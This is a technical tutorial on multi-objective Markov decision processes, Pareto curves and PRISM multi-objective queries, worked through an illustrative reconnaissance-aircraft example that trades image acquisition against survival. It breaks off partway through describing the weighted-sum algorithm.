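# Multi-objective trade-offs and Pareto curves in planning for autonomous systems

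## A mission with two goals, modelled as a Markov decision process

Multi-objective planning is automated planning for several goals at once, where doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. Autonomous vehicles often face this problem. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of minimising both travel time and fuel costs. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict between rules in Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A car behind a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane may have to break one of these rules.

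A planner that has a model of the vehicle's actions and their likely results can compute which combinations of results are attainable, and how much a gain on one goal worsens the result on another. The Pareto curve, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, consists of the attainable combinations in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. The operator, who sets the mission's priorities, approves a plan or supervises the vehicle, can then choose among them.

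An uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft has two goals: to obtain a usable image of a target and to return to base. It can stay at base, or it can fly past the target either at a distance (a standoff pass) or close up (a close pass). A standoff pass obtains the image with probability 0.5, and the aircraft survives it with probability 0.95. For a close pass, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. Obtaining the image and surviving the pass are independent events. The aircraft transmits the image immediately, so the operator keeps it even if the aircraft is lost. If the aircraft survives the first pass without obtaining the image, it can make one more pass of either kind or go home. Once it has the image, it goes home, and the flight home carries no risk. All these figures are illustrative.

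### States, actions and chance

The standard model for a problem of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state a controller picks an action, and the next state is then random. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) defines an MDP as a tuple $M = (S, \bar{s}, A, \delta)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $\bar{s}$ the initial state, $A$ the set of actions and $\delta$ the transition function. If the controller takes an available action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\delta(s,a)(s')$.

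These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future. The reconnaissance mission needs six states: at base; in the air with no image and one pass left; and four end states, with or without an image and with the aircraft home or lost. Whether a pass acquires the target is independent of whether the aircraft survives, so the transition probabilities are products. For example, a standoff pass acquires the target and leaves the aircraft intact with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

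| Action | Image, aircraft survives | Image, aircraft lost | No image, aircraft survives | No image, aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff pass | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Close pass | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

After a first pass, the outcome "no image, aircraft survives" leads to the state with one pass left. After a second pass, the same outcome means the aircraft returns home without an image.

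The model assumes that the controller always knows which state it is in, which here means that the aircraft can tell at once whether its image is usable. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes an extension for robots with imprecise or unreliable sensors, the partially observable MDP, which is considerably harder to analyse. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn more generally that a mathematical guarantee holds for the model, and that whether it also holds for the vehicle depends on how accurately the model describes the vehicle.

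### Policies and objectives

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, it is a function $\sigma$ that maps the history of the mission so far to a probability distribution over the actions now available. In verification, the field that checks systems against precise specifications, a policy is also called a "strategy", "adversary" or "scheduler". A policy is deterministic if it chooses a single action with certainty after every history, and memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state.

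The aircraft has three choices at base (stay, standoff, close) and three after a failed first pass (go home, standoff, close), so the mission has nine deterministic memoryless policies. The three that begin by staying at base differ only in what the aircraft would do in a state it never reaches, so they are effectively one plan, which leaves seven distinct plans in total.

Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines how the mission unfolds, so every possible course has a definite probability. An objective is a quantity that the policy should make large or small. Both objectives here are probabilities of reaching a set of states. For a target set $T$, $\Pr^{\sigma}(\Diamond T)$ is the total probability, under policy $\sigma$, of all courses that eventually enter $T$. For acquisition, $T$ contains the two end states with an image, and for survival it contains the two end states in which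 the aircraft is home.

The other common kind of objective is an expected total reward. A reward structure $\rho$ attaches a number $\rho(s,a)$ to each action in each state. The numbers add up along a course of the mission, and the objective is the average of that sum over all courses, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ExpTot}^{\sigma}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{i} \rho(s_i, a_i)\Big].$$

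A reward may also measure something to be minimised, such as fuel or flight time. Suppose each pass has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. If a plan allows a second pass, the expected total is 1 + 0.475 = 1.475 passes when the first is a standoff pass. It is only 1.08 when the first is a close pass, because a close pass rarely leaves the aircraft intact but still without its image.

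Reaching a state is a special case of reward, in which the first arrival earns 1 and later visits earn nothing. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) cites a general result that converts a problem mixing probabilities and rewards into one with only total rewards. The mission also fits the finite-horizon form used in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025), where each reward is a vector with one entry per objective and the final state earns its own reward. The four endings earn (1, 1) for an image and a returned aircraft, (1, 0) for an image alone, (0, 1) for the aircraft alone and (0, 0) for neither. The expected reward is then the pair of probabilities an operator wants to see, one for getting an image and one for getting the aircraft back.

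### Seven plans and their odds

Consider the plan "standoff then close": make a standoff pass and, if it brings no image and the aircraft survives, make a close pass.

The aircraft can acquire the image in two ways. It succeeds on the first pass with probability 0.5. It can also miss the image on the first pass, survive, and then succeed on the close pass, with probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.4275. The total probability of acquisition is 0.5 + 0.4275 = 0.9275.

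There are also two ways for the aircraft to get home. It can acquire the image on the first pass, survive and return, with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Or it can miss the image, survive, and then survive the close pass as well, with probability 0.475 × 0.8 = 0.38. Whether the close pass produces an image does not affect survival, because the aircraft goes home afterwards regardless. The total probability of getting home is 0.855.

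The same reasoning covers every plan with at least one pass. Let $a_1$ and $s_1$ be the acquisition and survival probabilities of the first pass, and $a_2$ and $s_2$ those of the second. Then

$$P(\text{acquisition}) = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,s_1\,a_2, \qquad P(\text{survival}) = s_1\,\big(a_1 + (1-a_1)\,s_2\big).$$

Going home after a failed first pass amounts to a second pass with $a_2 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$.

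| Policy | Probability of acquisition | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 1 |
| Standoff once | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Standoff twice | 0.7375 | 0.92625 |
| Standoff then close | 0.9275 | 0.855 |
| Close once | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Close then standoff | 0.94 | 0.796 |
| Close twice | 0.972 | 0.784 |

The names describe what the aircraft does if it needs a second pass, which it often does not. Under "close twice" it makes a second pass only 8% of the time, so that row differs little from "close once".

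### Domination and the Pareto curve

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If larger values are better, a policy with value vector $x$ dominates one with value vector $y$ when $x_i \geq y_i$ for every $i$ and $x_j > y_j$ for some $j$. For an objective such as fuel use, where smaller values are better, the inequalities are reversed.

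"Standoff then close" dominates "close once", with probabilities of 0.9275 against 0.9 for acquisition and 0.855 against 0.8 for survival. It is safer even though it can involve two passes over a defended target, because the close pass is the more dangerous one and the plan uses it less than half the time. Its total risk of losing the aircraft is 0.05 from the standoff pass plus 0.475 × 0.2 = 0.095 from the close pass, or 0.145 in all, against 0.2 for "close once". It also allows two attempts at the image. Within the model, an operator who cares only about these two probabilities has no reason to choose "close once". An operator who also cares about flight time might have one, because "close once" never needs a second pass. Domination depends on which objectives are included, and a dominated plan may no longer be dominated when another objective is added.

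None of the other six plans can be ruled out this way. With "close once" removed, the chance of acquisition rises and the chance of survival falls with each row down the table, so in any pair each plan is better on one objective. Such policies are called incomparable. Moving from "standoff then close" to "close twice" raises the chance of an image by 0.0445 and lowers the chance of getting the aircraft back by 0.071. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much the image and the aircraft are valued, which the transition probabilities don't specify. Roijers and colleagues explain that with a single objective, the values of any two policies from a given starting state can always be ranked, but vectors of values are only partially ordered, so finding the best policy requires additional information about how to prioritise the objectives.

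The Pareto curve, or Pareto front, collects the values that survive the comparison. If $V$ is the set of value vectors that policies can attain, the curve is

$$\{\,x \in V : \text{no } y \in V \text{ dominates } x\,\}.$$

$V$ covers all policies, including those that choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. These randomized policies add points between those listed in the table, which puts "close then standoff" below the curve. In a model with finitely many states, some policy attains each point on the curve exactly. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) contrasts this with programs that have infinitely many states, where policies may get arbitrarily close to a point on the curve without reaching it.

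Some researchers doubt that multi-objective planning is necessary. Roijers and colleagues cite the "reward hypothesis" of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. On that view, the operator should decide at the outset how many aircraft an image is worth and then use an ordinary planner. Roijers and colleagues reply, partly on practical grounds, that people often cannot state such a rate, particularly when a committee makes the decision. Setting the rate in advance also means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. An operator who cannot put a weight on survival may still be able to choose between a plan that gives 0.9275 with 0.855 and one that gives 0.972 with 0.784.

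Roijers and colleagues, however, do not regard the Pareto curve as the right answer by definition. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, call the front the complete solution of a multi-objective MDP. Roijers and colleagues would first ask how the user will eventually weigh the objectives, even if only in their head, and which policies the user will allow. For some answers, they would compute a different set of policies. The mission supports their view to some extent, since whether "close then standoff" belongs on the operator's list depends on whether the operator would accept a plan that includes a random draw.

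### Where the subject comes from

Operations researchers were the first to study MDPs with several objectives. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the guide to a software package for these models, dates strong research interest to the 1980s and mentions a survey for the journal *Interfaces* that found the "multi-objective nature of problems" to be one of the chief obstacles to using MDPs in practice. In 1982 Douglas J. White proposed extending the single-objective method of working backwards from the end of a process, so that it keeps the whole set of undominated vectors at each state instead of a single best value. *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983) gave conditions under which at least one undominated policy applies the same rule at every step, and showed that MDPs meet those conditions.

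White's method was influential but is wrong in general. In *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, Mifrani (2023) built a process with two states, two actions and three decisions, and checked all 64 of its policies. Six value vectors were undominated, but White's equations produced thirteen, including some that none of the 64 policies attains. The error arises because the equations choose a continuation separately for each possible next state, and two continuations may require different actions in the same later state. A policy that depends only on the current state and time cannot follow both, but one that also depends on past states can. The problem cannot arise with at most two decisions before the end, so White's equations are safe for the reconnaissance mission.

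Verification researchers took up the question in the 2000s. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) studied discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008; first version 2007) dropped the discounting and allowed objectives that describe a whole run of a system, for example that every request a client makes eventually receives a response. Etessami and colleagues judged that the operations research literature had paid little attention to how much computation the answers require. They proved that a computer can decide, in time polynomial in the size of the model, whether a given set of probabilities is attainable. Forejt and colleagues later set out three kinds of query: whether a policy meets several bounds together, how good one objective can be within bounds on the others,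 and what the whole curve looks like. PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for analysing probabilistic models, now support multi-objective analysis of MDPs.

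## Asking whether several goals can be met at once

An operator may start from requirements, for example that the reconnaissance mission must obtain its image with probability at least 0.9 and bring the aircraft home with probability at least 0.85. "Standoff then close" meets both, with probabilities of 0.9275 and 0.855. If the operator raises the second requirement to 0.9, none of the seven plans meets both, and neither does any random choice among them. For a mission this small, the table of plans is nearly enough to answer such questions. A model with thousands of states has far too many policies to list, so verification researchers defined a few standard forms of question, called queries, that a program can answer directly from the model.

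### One policy must meet every bound

Forejt and colleagues start from a list of bounds, each on the probability of reaching a target set or on an expected total reward. A conjunctive query, which they call an achievability query, is the question whether some policy satisfies every bound on the list. For lower bounds on $n$ probabilities, it is

$$\exists\,\sigma:\quad \Pr^{\sigma}(\Diamond T_1)\geq p_1 \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; \Pr^{\sigma}(\Diamond T_n)\geq p_n ,$$

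where $\exists$ stands for "there exists" and $\wedge$ for "and". The same $\sigma$ appears in every bound. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) builds the same condition into its definition of an achievable point, which requires a single policy whose expected value is at least the stated one for each objective.

Checking each goal separately does not show whether one policy can meet them all. The highest attainable probability of acquisition is 0.972, and the highest attainable probability of survival is 1, but no policy attains both values or comes close to doing so. The policy "close twice" achieves the highest probability of acquisition but brings the aircraft home with probability 0.784. Staying at base guarantees survival but never produces an image.

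The mistake is harder to spot when the bounds are moderate. Four of the plans acquire the image with probability at least 0.9, and three others bring the aircraft home with probability at least 0.9. Each requirement can therefore be met on its own, but no plan meets both.

Etessami and colleagues give a more extreme case, a small process with two places that the controller should keep revisiting forever. A policy can achieve either goal with certainty, but a deterministic or memoryless policy that has any chance of achieving the second goal has no chance of achieving the first. To give each goal a positive probability, the controller must make a random choice when it first reaches a certain state and remember that it has done so.

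### Writing the queries for PRISM

In PRISM's property language, `F` means "eventually" and `P` introduces a probability. Let the label "image" mark the two end states with an image, "home" the two in which the aircraft is home, and "lost" the two in which it is not. The starting state must not carry the label "home", or the aircraft would count as having returned before it took off. The operator's first question is then:

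```
multi(P>=0.9 [ F "image" ], P>=0.85 [ F "home" ])
```

The answer is true. With 0.9 in both places, it is false.

A numerical query leaves one objective open and finds the best value it can have while the others stay within their bounds. Forejt and colleagues define the maximum as the supremum of all $x$ for which the conjunctive query, with the bound "at least $x$" added, has the answer yes. As PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* explains, the user writes a question mark in place of the open bound:

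```
multi(Pmax=? [ F "image" ], P>=0.9 [ F "home" ])
```

A Pareto query leaves all the objectives open, and the result is the Pareto curve or an approximation to it:

```
multi(Pmax=? [ F "image" ], Pmax=? [ F "home" ])
```

Forejt and colleagues illustrate how the queries are related using an MDP that has two deterministic memoryless policies, with values (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). The bounds (0.2, 0.7) are attainable, but (0.4, 0.7) are not. A numerical query that keeps the second bound at 0.7 gives a maximum of 0.3 for the first objective, so the answer to a conjunctive query with that second bound is yes only if the first bound is at most 0.3. The Pareto curve determines the answers to conjunctive queries for all pairs of bounds.

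Rewards fit into the same notation. If a reward structure named "passes" counts 1 for each pass over the target, the smallest expected number of passes that still gives a 0.9 chance of an image is the answer to:

```
multi(R{"passes"}min=? [ C ], P>=0.9 [ F "image" ])
```

The `C` stands for the cumulative total over the whole mission. The answer is 1, which the plan "close once" achieves. That plan was dominated when acquisition and survival were the only objectives.

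### How large the conflict is

Numerical queries can show the operator how far apart the requirements are, which a plain "no" does not. If the probability of survival must be at least 0.9, the probability of acquisition can reach only 0.8075, and only by choosing randomly between "standoff twice" and "standoff then close". If acquisition must be at least 0.9, survival can reach only about 0.865. The operator can therefore keep the survival requirement and accept a chance of getting an image that is 0.0925 below the requirement, or keep the acquisition requirement and accept a chance of getting the aircraft back that is about 0.035 below the requirement.

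These two figures measure the same conflict in different units, so the smaller number is not necessarily the smaller sacrifice. Over a thousand missions, a drop of 0.035 in survival means about 35 more aircraft lost, and a drop of 0.0925 in acquisition means about 93 fewer images.

A program can also look for a compromise that relaxes both requirements. *Multi-Objective Task Assignment and Multiagent Planning with Hybrid GPU-CPU Acceleration* (2023) presents an algorithm for teams of agents that share out tasks. Given a set of cost and probability thresholds, the algorithm finds the closest attainable point. With both thresholds at 0.9, the closest point by straight-line distance is about 0.889 for acquisition and 0.870 for survival. Straight-line distance treats a difference of 0.01 in survival as equal to the same difference in acquisition, which the operator may not accept, so the algorithm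 also allows other measures of distance. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) generalises the open objective differently, by optimising a convex function of several total rewards under constraints.

Three or more goals can be impossible to meet together even when every pair of them can be met, so checking the goals in pairs can miss the conflict. Suppose the operator wants an acquisition probability of at least 0.9, a survival probability of at least 0.85 and an expected number of passes of at most 1. "Standoff then close" meets both probability bounds, "close once" meets the bounds on acquisition and passes, and "standoff once" meets the bounds on survival and passes, but no policy meets all three. With at most one expected pass and acquisition of at least 0.9, survival cannot exceed 0.8. Meeting both probability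 bounds requires at least 1.36 expected passes.

A "no" answer may be wrong, since probabilistic model checkers have contained bugs, as Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) point out in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. They therefore supply each answer with a certificate, a set of numbers that lets a user confirm the answer by checking some inequalities. When the answer to a conjunctive query on reachability probabilities is "no", the certificate consists of a weight for each goal and a number for each state.

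For the bounds 0.9 and 0.9, equal weights are enough. Award one point for an image and one for a returned aircraft, so that a policy's expected score is the sum of its two probabilities. Any policy that met both bounds would score at least 1.8. The certificate puts the highest possible expected score at 1.7825 from the base and 1.7 from the state with one pass left. To check this, the user tries each action in each state:

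- With one pass left, going home scores 1, a standoff pass 1.45 and a close pass 1.7.
- At base, staying scores 1. A standoff pass scores 0.975 from missions that end there, plus 0.475 × 1.7 from those that continue, or 1.7825. A close pass scores 1.62 + 0.08 × 1.7 = 1.756.

Since 1.7825 is less than 1.8, no policy can meet both bounds. Randomizing between policies cannot help because it only averages their scores.

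Some failed queries can only be ruled out with unequal weights. The bounds 0.9 and 0.88 add up to 1.78, so equal weights don't rule them out. Weights of 3 for the image and 8 for the aircraft do, because meeting both bounds requires a weighted score of at least 9.74 and no policy scores above 9.6225. Baier and colleagues show that whenever a query of this kind fails, some choice of weights rules it out.

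A "yes" answer also has a certificate, based on how often the policy takes each action on average. "Standoff then close" averages one standoff pass and 0.475 close passes per mission, so its acquisition probability is 1 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 0.9 = 0.9275. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the method to goals about the whole course of a run.

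### Both goals on the same flight

A conjunctive query bounds the probability of each goal separately, but it does not bound the probability that both goals succeed on the same mission. An operator considering "standoff then close" might want to know that joint probability, which is the chance of getting both the image and the aircraft.

The aircraft gets the image and returns with probability 0.817. It can do both on the first pass, with probability 0.475, or on the second, with probability 0.475 × 0.72 = 0.342. Multiplying the separate probabilities of acquisition and survival, 0.9275 and 0.855, gives 0.793, which is too low because the two are independent within a pass but not over the whole mission. If the first pass succeeds, the operator has the image and the aircraft avoids the dangerous close pass, so success on one goal makes success on the other more likely.

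The two separate probabilities only place the joint one within a range. If $a$ is the probability of acquisition and $s$ that of survival, then

$$\max(0,\;a+s-1)\;\leq\; P(\text{both})\;\leq\;\min(a,\,s),$$

which here means between 0.7825 and 0.855. To get the exact figure, the user has to make the joint event itself the objective, with both conditions inside one probability operator:

```
Pmax=? [ (F "image") & (F "home") ]
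```

The maximum is 0.817, so "standoff then close" is also the best plan for an operator who wants both the image and the aircraft. Brackets in the query can change the result. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, PRISM parses `F "image" & "home"` as `F ("image" & "home")`, which requires both labels to hold at the same moment. That makes no difference in this mission, because the labels are attached to the end states. In a model where "image" marked only the instant of the photograph, the query without brackets would give a joint probability of zero.

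Optimisation researchers make the same distinction between *joint* and *individual* chance constraints. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes a common way of replacing a joint constraint with individual ones. If the individual chances of failure add up to no more than the permitted joint chance of failure, the joint requirement holds. The method is safe but can reject a feasible requirement. Suppose the operator wants both goals to succeed with probability at least 0.8. The two chances of failure may then add up to at most 0.2, so the two chances of success must add up to at least 1.8. No policy achieves a sum above 1.7825, so the method rejects the requirement however the operator divides the 0.2, even though "standoff then close" meets the joint requirement by a clear margin.

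An operator may care just as much about the worst outcome, losing the aircraft without getting an image. For "standoff then close", this happens on the first pass with probability 0.025 and on the second with probability 0.475 × 0.02 = 0.0095, for a total of 0.0345.

| Policy | Image and aircraft | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Standoff once | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Standoff twice | 0.7006 | 0.0369 |
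| Standoff then close | 0.817 | 0.0345 |
| Close once | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Close then standoff | 0.758 | 0.022 |
| Close twice | 0.7776 | 0.0216 |

The last column ranks the plans very differently from the survival probabilities. "Standoff twice" brings the aircraft home more often than any plan with a close pass, but it is the most likely to end with neither aircraft nor image. "Close once" loses the aircraft in a fifth of missions, though usually after transmitting the picture. To find the lowest probability of the worst outcome that is compatible with acquisition of at least 0.9, the operator can use:

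```
multi(Pmin=? [ F ("lost" & !"image") ], P>=0.9 [ F "image" ])
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The answer is 0.02, again attained by "close once".

Averages can mislead in a similar way. A limit of 1.5 on the expected number of passes allows "standoff then close", which averages 1.475, even though that plan needs a second pass on almost half of its missions. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies requirements that each set a minimum probability of a quantity meeting a threshold. The operator could use such a requirement to limit the chance of a second pass to, say, 0.1. Separate requirements still don't determine the probability of meeting all of them at once, and the paper treats maximising that joint probability as a different problem.

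### Goals about the course of the mission

Reaching an end state is the simplest kind of goal. Goals can also concern the order or timing of events, and verification researchers write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. PRISM's multi-objective queries use a variety called linear temporal logic (LTL).

| Goal | PRISM form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | `F "image"` | the aircraft obtains an image at some point |
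| Avoid | `G !"lost"` | the aircraft is never lost |
| Avoid until | `!"restricted" U "cleared"` | it stays out of restricted airspace until it has clearance, and clearance does come |
| Reach in time | `F<=1 "image"` | it obtains an image within one step |

"Reach home" and "never be lost" have the same probability in the reconnaissance mission, because every flight ends with the aircraft either home or lost after at most two passes. If the model let the aircraft circle forever, a policy could satisfy the second goal without satisfying the first. Similarly, an "until" goal fails if clearance never arrives, even if the aircraft has kept out the whole time. The "weak until" operator, `W`, counts that case as a success.

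Time limits can change the trade-off considerably. In a model without a real-time clock, the limit counts steps, and in this mission each pass is one step. With survival of at least 0.85, acquisition can reach about 0.931 without a time limit, but only about 0.767 if the image must come from the first pass. Nearly all the advantage of "standoff then close" comes from the second attempt, which this limit rules out.

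Goals such as "visit the northern sector infinitely often" suit a patrol with no planned end. PRISM accepts such goals in multi-objective queries, written as `G F "north"`, along with time-bounded reachability and reward objectives. Its default method, value iteration, can handle time bounds and Pareto queries, but its linear-programming method cannot.

Time limits are harder to combine within a joint event. Mavridou (2025), in *Question about time-bounded operators*, reported that PRISM rejected a formula with two time-bounded conditions inside one probability operator, but accepted it when only one remained. A modeller can avoid the problem by adding a counter to the state, as in the reconnaissance mission, where the state records that one pass is left. Forejt and colleagues caution that this generally becomes impractical in large models because each counter value needs its own copy of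 the states.

### Some policy or every policy

The same formula has different meanings inside and outside `multi`. Alone, `P>=0.9 [ F "image" ]` means that *every* policy obtains the image with probability at least 0.9. This is false, because the aircraft may stay at base. Inside `multi`, the formula is part of a question about whether *some* policy meets all the goals at once, and "close once" does. A user who moves the formula into or out of `multi` gets no warning that its meaning has changed.

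A planner usually needs the "some" form, because it chooses the policy. The "every" form is appropriate when someone else makes the choices, or when a requirement must hold whatever the controller does. For example, every policy in this mission brings the aircraft home with probability at least 0.784, which is the probability under "close twice", the most dangerous policy.

Neither form guarantees the outcome of an individual flight. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (2026) studies models with real-time clocks and lets a conjunctive query combine probability bounds with "sure" objectives, which must hold on every possible run under the chosen policy. If the aircraft's return were a sure objective, the only policy that met it would be to stay at base, so the chance of getting an image would be zero.

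Requirements in practice also contain "or" and "if". Etessami and colleagues showed that queries with these connectives are not much more expressive than those that use only "and". Such a requirement can be rewritten as a list of alternatives, each consisting only of bounds joined by "and". A policy satisfies the requirement exactly when it satisfies at least one alternative, so the program can check the alternatives one at a time. An upper bound on the probability of an event becomes a lower bound on the probability that it does not happen, and an exact value becomes both an upper and a lower bound.

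Suppose the operator wants acquisition of at least 0.9, and either survival of at least 0.88 or a chance of at most 0.025 of ending with neither image nor aircraft. This gives two conjunctive queries:

- Acquisition of at least 0.9 with survival of at least 0.88 is unattainable, since survival cannot exceed about 0.865.
- Acquisition of at least 0.9 with at most 0.025 for the worst outcome is attainable, for instance by "close once".

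The answer is yes, but the number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement. Ten independent either-or conditions joined by "and" produce 1,024 conjunctive queries.

A conjunctive query can be used to check a claim about every policy by searching for a counterexample. For example, consider the claim that any policy with acquisition of at least 0.9 loses the aircraft with probability at least 0.13. A counterexample would be a policy with acquisition of at least 0.9 and survival above 0.87. The query finds no such policy, which proves the claim.

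Etessami and colleagues wanted this generality so that engineers could verify a large system in parts. An engineer might prove that a camera unit delivers usable data with a certain probability, and then that the flight software meets its requirement whenever its input is that reliable. For the second proof, the engineer must show that no policy for the software's inputs satisfies the assumption while violating the requirement. This is a conjunctive query with a negative answer.

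Conjunctive queries cannot express some questions about several goals. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) gives the example of whether a policy can reach two targets with equal probability, whatever that probability is. The reconnaissance mission has such a policy, a random choice between "standoff twice" and "standoff then close" that gives acquisition and survival a probability of about 0.875 each. A conjunctive query can test for the pair (0.875, 0.875) if given those numbers, but it cannot require only that the two probabilities be equal.

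## Computing the Pareto curve

A program can answer the queries in the previous section without listing the policies. It can turn the query into a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every condition compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. It can also solve a series of single-goal planning problems, each combining the goals using different weights, and build the curve from their solutions. Linear programming came first, but the weighted method can handle larger models and is the usual way to draw a curve.

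### Plans as expected action counts

Etessami and colleagues give the linear program one variable $y_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ where the controller still has a choice. The variable stands for the expected number of times the controller takes $a$ in $s$. The certificate for a "yes" answer in the previous section is based on the same counts.

Only some sets of numbers correspond to a policy, because the aircraft must leave a state exactly as often as it arrives there. For every such state $s$, the flow-balance equation is

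$$\sum_{a} y_{s,a} \;=\; \alpha(s) + \sum_{s',a'} \delta(s',a')(s)\; y_{s',a'},$$

where $\alpha(s)$ is the probability that the mission starts in $s$. The left side counts departures, and the right side counts starts and arrivals. No variable may be negative.

The reconnaissance mission has two states with a choice, the base ($b$) and the state with one pass left ($m$), so it needs six variables and two equations:

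$$y_{b,\text{stay}} + y_{b,\text{standoff}} + y_{b,\text{close}} = 1,$$

$$y_{m,\text{home}} + y_{m,\text{standoff}} + y_{m,\text{close}} = 0.475\,y_{b,\text{standoff}} + 0.08\,y_{b,\text{close}}.$$

Each goal adds one inequality. With each pass's chance of obtaining the image as its coefficient, a lower bound $p_1$ on acquisition becomes

$$0.5\,(y_{b,\text{standoff}} + y_{m,\text{standoff}}) + 0.9\,(y_{b,\text{close}} + y_{m,\text{close}}) \geq p_1 .$$

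For a lower bound $p_2$ on survival, the inequality adds up all the ways of ending the mission at home:

$$y_{b,\text{stay}} + 0.475\,y_{b,\text{standoff}} + 0.72\,y_{b,\text{close}} + y_{m,\text{home}} + 0.95\,y_{m,\text{standoff}} + 0.8\,y_{m,\text{close}} \geq p_2 .$$

The bounds can all be met at once exactly when some set of numbers satisfies all the conditions. For a numerical query, the program maximises the left side of one inequality and keeps the others as constraints. If survival must be at least 0.9, the best solution has $y_{b,\text{standoff}} = 1$, $y_{m,\text{standoff}} = 0.3$ and $y_{m,\text{close}} = 0.175$, with the rest at zero. Acquisition is then 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1575 = 0.8075, the maximum given in the previous section.

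To turn the solution into a policy, the program divides each count by the total for its state:

$$\sigma(s)(a) = \frac{y_{s,a}}{\sum_{a'} y_{s,a'}} .$$

The aircraft always starts with a standoff pass. If it needs a second pass, it makes another standoff pass with probability 0.3/0.475, or about 0.632, and a close pass with probability 0.368. When the total for a state is zero, the aircraft never reaches that state, so the choice of action there does not matter.

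The method fails if an expected count is infinite, which could happen in a model that let the aircraft circle forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore first delete every state that has no route to any target. They then show how to adjust any policy for the remaining states so that it always has some chance of reaching a target, without lowering the probability of any goal below its bound. After this change, a memoryless policy has finite counts.

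The linear program's size is proportional to the model's, so it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model. The program's structure explains why the certificates for "no" answers in the previous section have one number for each flow-balance equation and one weight for each goal's inequality.

### Why the attainable set is convex

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of attainable values is convex because an operator can choose between two policies at random before take-off. If the first policy has values $x$ and the second has values $y$, choosing the first with probability $\lambda$ gives $\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y$. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 covers the segment between $x$ and $y$.

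The linear program describes the set with a finite list of linear conditions, so the set has flat sides and finitely many corners. With two goals, it is a polygon.

The variables in the linear program describe memoryless policies. Etessami and colleagues show that, for goals of reaching an end state, policies that use the whole history of the mission can do no better. Suppose such a policy attained a point $r$ outside the set that memoryless policies attain. Because that set is convex, a straight line separates it from $r$, so there are non-negative weights $w$ for which $r$ has a higher weighted sum than any point in the set. If an image earns $w_1$ points and a returned aircraft earns $w_2$, the problem becomes maximising a single expected score, and a classical theorem guarantees that some deterministic memoryless policy achieves the maximum. No policy can therefore score more than the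 best memoryless one, which contradicts the assumption about $r$.

The same theorem implies that each corner of the Pareto curve has a deterministic plan that attains it and is best for some weighting of the goals. In the reconnaissance mission, the corners are "stay home", "standoff twice", "standoff then close" and "close twice". "Standoff once" is on the curve but is not a corner. It falls on the line between "stay home" and "standoff twice" because the first and second standoff passes both lose, on average, a tenth of an aircraft per image.

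### Searching one weighting at a time

The weighted-sum algorithm of Forejt and colleagues finds the corners of the Pareto curve without solving the large linear program. The algorithm generates the weights as search directions, so they do not represent anyone's priorities.

Suppose the program chooses weights $w_1$ for acquisition and $w_2$ for survival, then finds the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the two probabilities. That policy's probabilities give an attainable point $q$. No attainable point $x$ can have $w \cdot x$ greater than $w \cdot q$, so each round gives a point on the curve and a straight line that the curve cannot cross.

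The program uses value iteration to find the best policy for a given weighting. It starts each state's value at zero, then repeatedly updates it to the best sum, over all actions, of the immediate weighted reward and the expected value of the next state. When no value changes by more than a small threshold, the program fixes the chosen actions and computes the probability of each goal separately.

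With weights in the ratio 2 to 9 and one pass left, going home scores 9, a standoff pass 9.55 and a close pass 9. At base, staying scores 9, a standoff pass 5.275 + 0.475 × 9.55 = 9.811, and a close pass 8.28 + 0.08 × 9.55 = 9.044. The best policy is therefore "standoff twice". The calculation finds it by comparing three actions in each of two states, without listing the seven plans.

For two goals, the whole algorithm runs as follows:

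1. Optimise each goal alone, which gives the two ends of the curve.
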